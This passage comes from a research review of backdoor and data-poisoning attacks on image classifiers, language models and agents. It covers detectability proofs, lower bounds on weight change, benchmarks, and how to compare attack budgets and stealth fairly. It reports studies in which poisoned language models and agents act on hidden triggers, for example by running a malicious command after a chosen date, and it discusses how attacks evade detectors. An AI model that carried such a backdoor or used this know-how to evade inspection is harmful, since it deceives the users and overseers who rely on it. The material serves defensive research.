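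An inspector who has the original weights could detect the backdoor in the tested ResNet-18 models by subtracting them, even though the proof allows the inspector to know these weights. Over ten classes, the squared changes from noise add up to about $5{,}120\tau^2$, with a typical random variation of $101\tau^2$. If $\theta$ were 5, the signal would add $50\tau^2$ on average, and the total would reveal little. With $\theta$ at 9,200, the signal adds $92{,}000\tau^2$, and about 95% of the squared change lies along a single direction, which standard principal component analysis would find immediately. The tested models are protected mainly by the inspector's lack of access to the original weights.

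Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger without using the original weights. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. Chance alone would produce advantages of this size, because each setting had only ten backdoored models and ten clean references. A test that randomly flagged 30% of both groups would show an average advantage of about 0.16. UNICORN did better in two settings. On house numbers with ResNet-18, it flagged 90% of backdoored models and 40% of clean ones. These results show that three existing detectors are unreliable against the attack, a much weaker claim than the theorem's.

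### Using a direction the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction in the hidden representation that the network already uses to distinguish two classes, rather than adding noise. They then find a change to the image that moves its representation along that direction. The attack makes the network classify images from one chosen class as another, and the delivered model differs from the clean one only in its output layer.

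This brings the attack closer to the models people actually use, but the proof no longer applies. The hidden direction is no longer random, so an inspector may be able to estimate it, and the clean weights no longer follow a known distribution. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still impractical in some settings, because trained weights already vary strongly in some directions and a test could wrongly flag a learned feature as a planted one. They have not worked out how strong the planted signal can be before detection becomes practical. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which is still an open problem. The conjecture also assumes that the inspector has no clean model and cannot train one.

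They tested ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using 16 combinations of network and class pair. The table shows six of them. The trigger columns give the share of triggered images that received the target label. Clipping is a defence that limits the size of the largest weights.

| Network | Original class → target | Trigger on clean model (%) | Trigger on backdoored model (%) | After clipping (%) | Clean accuracy before → after attack (%) |
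|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ship → truck | 33 | 93 | 92 | 94 → 91 |
| ResNet18 | Erythroblast → basophil | 49 | 90 | 54 | 98 → 97 |
| ResNet18 | Lymphocytes → debris | 27 | 88 | 35 | 93 → 87 |
| Transformer | Basophil → eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 92 | 99 → 99 |
| Transformer | Car → truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 → 94 |
| Transformer | Fat → background | 96 | 100 | 100 | 94 → 94 |

Across all 16 combinations, the trigger worked on 93% of images in the backdoored models and 53% in the clean ones. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from the trigger acting as an adversarial example. For cars and trucks, the backdoor added only four percentage points. The backdoor's effect is much clearer in the transformer that confused basophils with eosinophils, two types of white blood cell, because the same trigger never worked on the clean model.

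The undetectability conjecture covers the planted signal in the weights, but not the trigger. An inspector who examines the inputs might notice the altered images even if no test of the weights could find the backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues' clipping results do not fully support their report that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. Clipping removed most of the increase in attack success that the backdoor had caused for both erythroblasts and lymphocytes. For erythroblasts, success fell to 54%, close to the 49% that the trigger achieved on the clean model, and clean accuracy was still 96%. For lymphocytes, success fell to 35%, compared with 27% on the clean model, and clean accuracy was 84%.

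### A lower bound on the weight change

In 2022, Tang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked how far a backdoor must move the weights. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The backdoor distance between the clean task $P$ and the backdoored task $Q$ is

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_h\left(\mathbb E_P[h(x,y)]-\mathbb E_Q[h(x,y)]\right)$$

where $h$ can be any rule that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they never produce the same pair. This is the measure on which Wasserstein Backdoor scored lower than BadNets.

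A backdoor that targets more inputs tends to have a larger distance. To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of ordinary inputs that the backdoor targets and call the result $\alpha$. If a backdoor targets 10% of inputs and the distance is 0.05, then $\alpha=0.5$.

Their lower bound is

$$\|\omega_b-\omega_P\|_2\ge\frac{\kappa\sqrt{mL}}{\|\phi(X)\|_2}\,\alpha$$

where $\omega_b$ and $\omega_P$ are the backdoored and clean weights, and $X$ is a set of $m$ inputs from $L$ classes. The matrix $\phi(X)$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The number $\kappa$ is how many times more common the targeted clean inputs are than their triggered versions in ordinary data. If everything else stays fixed, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the minimum distance in L2 norm.

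In a linear approximation of training, the change in the outputs equals $\phi(X)$ times the change in the weights. A matrix cannot stretch a vector by a factor greater than the matrix's norm, so if the outputs must change by 6 and the norm of $\phi(X)$ is 3, the weights must move by at least 2.

The bound also assumes a fixed trigger, two well-trained models, and a backdoored task in which triggered inputs are exactly as common as in ordinary data. This last condition is hard to meet for some attacks. Tang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ at about 395 for BadNets, which in their setup corresponds to about 13 poisoned images. BadNets failed more than half the time with 25, so a model with 13 would hardly count as well trained. They estimated $\kappa$ at about 22 for their own attack, or roughly 230 images. That attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with 250, so the assumptions fit it much better.

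A large backdoor distance does not guarantee that a given test of the weights will work. Tang and colleagues ran ABS, a scanner that looks for neurons with too much influence, on 200 clean and 200 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack. Its accuracy was 100% for BadNets, 59.8% for Wasserstein Backdoor and 51.0% for their own attack, where guessing would give 50%. Across these three attacks, accuracy rose with distance. But ABS was only 62.8% and 58.8% accurate on two other attacks with even larger distances than BadNets. One builds its trigger from ordinary image features, and the other uses a different trigger for each image.

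### Why the bound and the hardness results do not conflict

The lower bound implies that a difference must exist, while the hardness results concern how much computation it takes to find one. In the sparse PCA problem, the two distributions differ, and an inspector with enough samples and unlimited computing power could find the difference by trying every possible set of coordinates for the hidden direction. There are about $2\times10^{38}$ ways to choose 22 coordinates out of 512, far too many to check one by one.

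The lower bound also measures the distance from a clean model, which the inspector may not have. Training another clean model might not help, because experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a different random start moves the weights much further than a backdoor does. The inspector would then be unable to distinguish the distance caused by the backdoor from ordinary variation between training runs.

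Under the bound, a backdoor with a large $\alpha$ requires the weights to change by a certain amount, but a change of that size does not imply a backdoor. Sparse Backdoor's clean reference has no backdoor, yet its weights have also moved away from the original. When $\theta$ is small, the backdoored model is nearly the same distance from the original, so measuring that distance does not distinguish the two.

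### Comparing with a trusted copy

A user who has a trusted copy of the original weights can detect any edit, even to a single bit, by comparing the two files. This works whatever hardness assumption the backdoor relies on. The comparison does not always reveal whether the edit is a backdoor, since harmless noise also changes the file, but the user can discard the altered file and use the trusted one either way.

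This defence works against someone who tampers with a model after its release, but not against a malicious publisher, because the trusted copy would already contain the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues assume the second case, where an outside company trains the model and the customer never sees a clean version. The defence is also less useful after legitimate fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight. The user would then need to trust whoever did the fine-tuning or repeat it from the original.

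### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on removing backdoors without detecting them first, and cite a theoretical paper on this, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025). The hardness theorem does not rule out this approach. A user can apply the same treatment to every model they download, whether or not it has a backdoor, and accept some delay or loss of accuracy.

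Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Against Sparse Backdoor, it cut the attack's success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but left it above 99% for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10. The recovery in accuracy can also be falsely reassuring. One round of fine-tuning raised the small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, almost its original level, but the backdoor still worked on nearly every triggered image.

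Because Sparse Backdoor changes only the fully connected layers, a user with enough labelled images could discard those layers and train new ones on top of the existing encoder. That would remove every weight the attacker had changed, and the user wouldn't need to find the hidden direction. The same approach would remove the edited output layer in the attack by Eggen and colleagues. But their triggers worked about half the time on clean models, so the repaired model might still misclassify many of the triggered images.

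## How can attacks with different budgets be compared fairly?

Papers usually give an attack's data budget as a poisoning rate, but two attacks with the same rate can involve very different tasks. The number of poisoned examples is often more informative, though it does not determine success by itself. Neither figure describes an attacker who edits weights. A fair comparison has to hold the attacker's capabilities constant, measure several kinds of change and check that the attacks work about equally well.

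### What a poisoning rate leaves out

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared attacks that earlier papers had tested under different conditions. In one experiment, they kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Attack success did not change consistently with size, and two of the attacks ranked differently on small training sets than on large ones.

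They then built a benchmark that tests every attack on randomly chosen images and classes, with the same limit on how far a poisoned image may differ from the original. In the transfer tests, the victim keeps an encoder trained on other images and trains a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, so the poisoning rate is 1% in both settings.

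| Attack | Uses a trigger | Transfer, attacker has the encoder (%) | Transfer, attacker lacks the encoder (%) | From scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | No | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | No | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | No | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | No | – | – | 26.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

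The four attacks without a trigger try to change the predicted label of one chosen image, so they are not backdoors, but they have the same kind of budget. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's encoder and 8.5% when the attacker prepared the poison on a different network. It succeeded 2.3% of the time when the victim's network was trained from scratch, even with 20 times as many poisoned images. Witches' Brew succeeded far more often in that test.

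The same attack can give very different results even with the same number of poisoned images in the same dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the clean-label backdoor in the table, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry introduced in 2018. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 86% of the time when they recreated one of its original tests, but 1% of the time in their own from-scratch benchmark test. The benchmark allows half as much change to each pixel, uses more common networks, and flips and crops the training images at random.

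### Neither the rate nor the count is enough

BadNets and Blend show the problem for ordinary backdoors. Tajalli and colleagues ran both at a poisoning rate of 0.3% on four datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned images | BadNets success (%) | Blend success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 100 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 150 | 99.8 | 88.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 300 | 94.0 | 84.2 |
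| Imagenette | about 9,500 | about 28 | 86.7 | 73.5 |

Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned images alone explains the results. Each attack's success varied across the four datasets even though the rate was the same, and neither attack did best on Tiny ImageNet, which had twice as many poisoned images as CIFAR-10. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so the reason for the variation cannot be determined from the table. Each figure comes from a single network, but the order of the datasets by success rate is the same for both attacks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

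For clean-label attacks, the size of the target class also limits the poisoning rate. In CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the data, so the rate cannot exceed 1%. Tajalli and colleagues ran Narcissus at up to 5% on CIFAR-10, or half of the target class, but at no more than 0.7% on CIFAR-100, or 70% of the target class. An attacker can therefore alter most of a class even at a low rate.

### A near-constant count in language models

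*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters much more in language models than their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models normally train on more text, so each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave 72 models.

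The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant a noticeable loss of quality. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

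Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, a 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack used.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean text. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, so at least in fine-tuning the result does not depend on using a larger model.

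Other factors mattered besides the number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, the researchers continued training a half-trained model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the model needed more of them to learn the switch. They suggest that it has to learn the behaviour over a certain number of separate steps. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the backdoor.

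Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Later results suggest that the number of examples needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a fine-tuned model that replies "Sure" when the input contains the trigger. The threshold was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion weights.

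A more complicated behaviour needed many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent, a language model that can run commands, to add a malicious command to its normal work once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and runs produced it regularly only from about 1,000.

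The proportion of poisoned examples still mattered for stealth. When they did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did, only 7 of 27 met that threshold. So in these tests, whether the model learned the malicious behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples, while their proportion largely determined whether it learned to misbehave only when the trigger was present.

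Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also studied agents, but poisoned the text used in the first stage of training and then trained the models on clean data in later stages. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned, so the poisoning rate and count were the same for all model sizes. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's files, the attack's success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

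With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, 2,500 poisoned documents gave the largest model a success rate of only 1.4%, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as many documents reached 0.8%. These results show that 250 is not a general threshold, but they don't contradict the earlier study, because the behaviour was harder and the model had gone through clean training after the poisoning.

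Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. If each independent attempt works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A backdoor that works 1% of the time would then score about 27.5%. The number of attempts is therefore part of the attack budget and should be the same for every attack being compared.

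### Fixing access and counting changes

Researchers should decide what the attacker can do before comparing attacks. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about poisoning rates. An outsider who slips data into someone else's training set has to keep the rate low to avoid notice, so 5% or less is a fair test. A dishonest company that trains the model itself can poison as much of the data as it likes, so a defence against it has to work at high rates too.

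A comparison designed for a more powerful attacker can include attacks that need less access, but the reverse is not true. For example, a test of dishonest trainers can include both BadNets and Grond, since a trainer can also poison data, but a test limited to data poisoning cannot include Grond. If BadNets does slightly worse in the first test, researchers should also report that it needs less control.

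To measure weight changes, the researcher has to choose a reference model. If the attacker starts from a finished clean model, that model is the natural choice. If the attacker trains from random weights, the best reference is a clean model trained from the same random weights on the same images in the same order, because different starting weights alone can change the final weights much more than a backdoor does.

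The number of changed weights also depends on the rule for counting a weight as changed. Suppose an attacker moves every weight by 0.001, and the network's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5. An exact comparison counts all of them as changed. In an 8-bit format, neighbouring stored values are about 0.004 apart, so only about a quarter of the weights would round to a different value. With a threshold of 0.002, none would count. Each count is correct under its own rule, so a paper that reports a percentage should state which rule it used. It should also give the total distance and the largest single change, because a low count doesn't rule out large changes.

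### Matching success before comparing stealth

Testing at a single budget can make a good attack look bad. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, several image triggers did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% but worked consistently well at about 5%. Researchers should therefore plot each attack's success rate over a range of budgets. If two attacks' curves cross, neither attack is stronger in general, but the plot still shows which one needs a smaller budget to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%.

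The next step is to compare the attacks' footprints at equal success and equal clean accuracy, because a failed backdoor can leave little to find. For example, a researcher could require at least 95% success and a loss of no more than one point of clean accuracy, then compare the attacks at the smallest budget with which each meets both requirements. The researcher can still report an attack that never meets them, but shouldn't call it stealthy. Many papers don't report enough to make this comparison. *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that only 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences report clean accuracy.

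Tajalli and colleagues recommend that any paper claiming an attack is stealthy in general report at least one measure each for the image, the hidden representations and the weights. Even for just one of these, the choice of measure can change which attack ranks as stealthier. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch changed the image less than Blend in L2 norm (2.84 compared with 4.92), but its largest change to a single pixel value was about four times as large (0.811 compared with 0.191).

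Image size also affects these measures. DFBA's patch had almost the same L2 norm on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but its mean squared change was six times smaller on Imagenette because the images have more pixels. Some attackers also use a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data. The Narcissus trigger had an L2 norm of 3.43 in the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 9.98 at test time, so a paper should state which norm it reports. Someone who checks training data would see the fainter version, while someone who monitors a deployed model would see the stronger one.

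Finally, the researcher has to repeat the runs. Near the threshold in the agent experiments, four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues with the same data ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run could have supported almost any conclusion. For attacks that aim at one image per trial, the standard error of a success rate $p$ over $N$ independent trials is

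$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for 10 trials and 5 points for 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that earlier papers had used between 10 and 50 trials. For backdoors, testing more images on one network does not make up for having few trials, because the results still apply only to that network.

### When the ranking depends on the unit

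The table compares four hypothetical attacks on the same clean model, which has 10 million weights. All four attackers have full access to the model and use the same trigger. Each attack succeeds on 98% of triggered images and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Lower values mean that the attack leaves less to find.

| Attack | Weights changed | L2 distance | Silhouette score |
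|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Q | 10,000,000 | 3 | 0.10 |
| R | 50,000 | 10 | 0.30 |
| S | 2,000 | 35 | 0.55 |

P ranks first and Q last by the number of weights changed, but Q ranks first and P third by distance. Which unit matters depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who has to store the changes in a small malicious chip would prefer P, while one who wants to pass the edit off as light fine-tuning would prefer Q.

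P beats S on all three measures whatever the unit, so there is no reason to choose S if these measures cover everything that matters. An attack is on the Pareto frontier if no other attack does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier here consists of P, Q and R, although R is not the best on any single measure.

The frontier does not show which of the three is stealthiest, because that depends on whether an inspector counts changed weights, measures how far they moved or looks at hidden representations. The frontier depends on which measures are included. If S had the lowest channel Lipschitz bound, adding that measure would put S back on the frontier.

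With enough measures, almost every attack is on the frontier, so the comparison may rule out very few. If ten attacks were ranked randomly and independently on each measure, the frontier would contain on average about three of them with two measures, five with three and seven with four.

The same happens with real attacks. In Tajalli and colleagues' data, four of the ten attacks are on the frontier of average ranks for the image, the representations and the weights: BppAttack, WaNet, Grond and Adap-Patch. BadNets narrowly misses it because it ties with WaNet on the weights and loses to it on the other two. But this comparison mixes attackers with different access. When the five attacks that only poison data are compared with each other, all are on the frontier, so none can be ruled out by rank. Among the four that control training, only DFST drops out, because Grond beats it on all three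 measures. The averages also include some backdoors that mostly failed, so they do not meet the condition of equal success.

### Is surviving defences a fair test?

A researcher could run defences against the attacks and see which attacks survive, instead of choosing between footprints. This is closer to what users care about, since a footprint that no defence can exploit may do the attacker little harm. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made such tests easier to repeat by implementing 20 attacks and 32 defences in shared code, with the same procedure for preparing data, running attacks and measuring results. It also provides a leaderboard and the trained models.

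The benchmark covers five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets, with 11,492 evaluations of an attack against a defence. Testing all 20 attacks against all 32 defences in every setting would take $20\times32\times5\times4\times4=51{,}200$ evaluations, so the benchmark covers less than a quarter of the combinations. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to implement or reproduce. They divide attacks into those that poison data and those that also control training. Their 20 attacks do not include DFBA, subnet replacement or the handcrafted attack, so the leaderboard cannot be used to compare attacks that edit a few weights with the others.

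Test conditions also strongly affect which attacks survive. *SoK* reports over 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences, five attacks, four networks and three datasets. The table shows some of its CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and networks, at the lowest and highest poisoning rates tested.

| Defence | Attack success at 0.5% (%) | Attack success at 20% (%) | Clean accuracy at 0.5% (%) | Clean accuracy at 20% (%) |
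|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 17.5 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 25.0 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| AIBD | 0.0 | 23.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Raising the poisoning rate helped the attacks survive spectral signatures and Metasift, but not Trap and Replace or NAD. Part of the increase in attack success may reflect attacks that were already stronger before the defence, which is another reason to report success both before and after it. AIBD stopped every attack at the lower rate, but it left the model barely better than guessing, so this hardly counts as a successful defence.

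A defence can do well on one dataset and badly on another. On ImageNet, Metasift kept clean accuracy at about 71% and cut attack success to below 1%, while NAD reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero. The researchers used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved some of these results. When they repeated a BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied considerably between runs for more than half of them.

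Most published defences are also tested against a narrow set of attacks. The review found that over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10 and that none of the five most commonly tested attacks was newer than 2021. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to evade it. A new attack may therefore evade these defences only because it differs from the older attacks they were designed to stop.

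Tajalli and colleagues use defences as an independent check on their footprint measures, not to define stealth. A defence that works must have exploited some difference the attack made, but one that fails may have targeted the wrong place, as two fine-tuning defences did with DFBA. A fair test would use defences that examine different places, give each one only the data and access a real defender would have, and require the repaired model to keep most of its clean accuracy. The lowest attack success that any defence leaves is more informative than the average, because a defender needs only one method that works.

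### One score or several?

A single score would make attacks much easier to compare. A frontier that contains nearly every attack does little to help someone choose which ones to test a defence against. A fixed score would also stop researchers from picking whichever measure favours their own attack. Testing everything takes a lot of computing time, and the successful experiments for *SoK* took more than 170 days. The review calls for a public list of baseline results and community-run leaderboards so that researchers do not have to repeat each other's work.

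The main objection to combining measures is that it requires deciding how much each one counts, and there is no neutral way to decide. If an attack's score is the average of its ranks for the image, the representations and the network's weights, Narcissus comes sixth out of ten and Blend seventh in the data from Tajalli and colleagues. If the score is instead the attack's worst rank, because an inspector might look anywhere, Blend rises to third and Narcissus falls to ninth. Grond comes first under both methods, so the top result is less sensitive to the choice than those below it.

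Combined rankings were also less stable than separate ones when Tajalli and colleagues left out the failed attacks. They warn that attackers could design an attack to do well on any fixed set of measures, which is easier when there is only one score to improve. Three of the researchers, Behrad Tajalli, Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek, also worked on the review that calls for leaderboards. The two positions are compatible because a leaderboard can list results from fixed tests without adding them together.

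A single score is easier to justify for one specific decision. A company that downloads finished image classifiers could choose inspections it can run, let them wrongly reject 1% of clean models, and rank attacks by how many backdoored models get through. Its choice of inspections would determine how much each footprint counts. The ranking would not apply to a company that collects its own training data and can check it.
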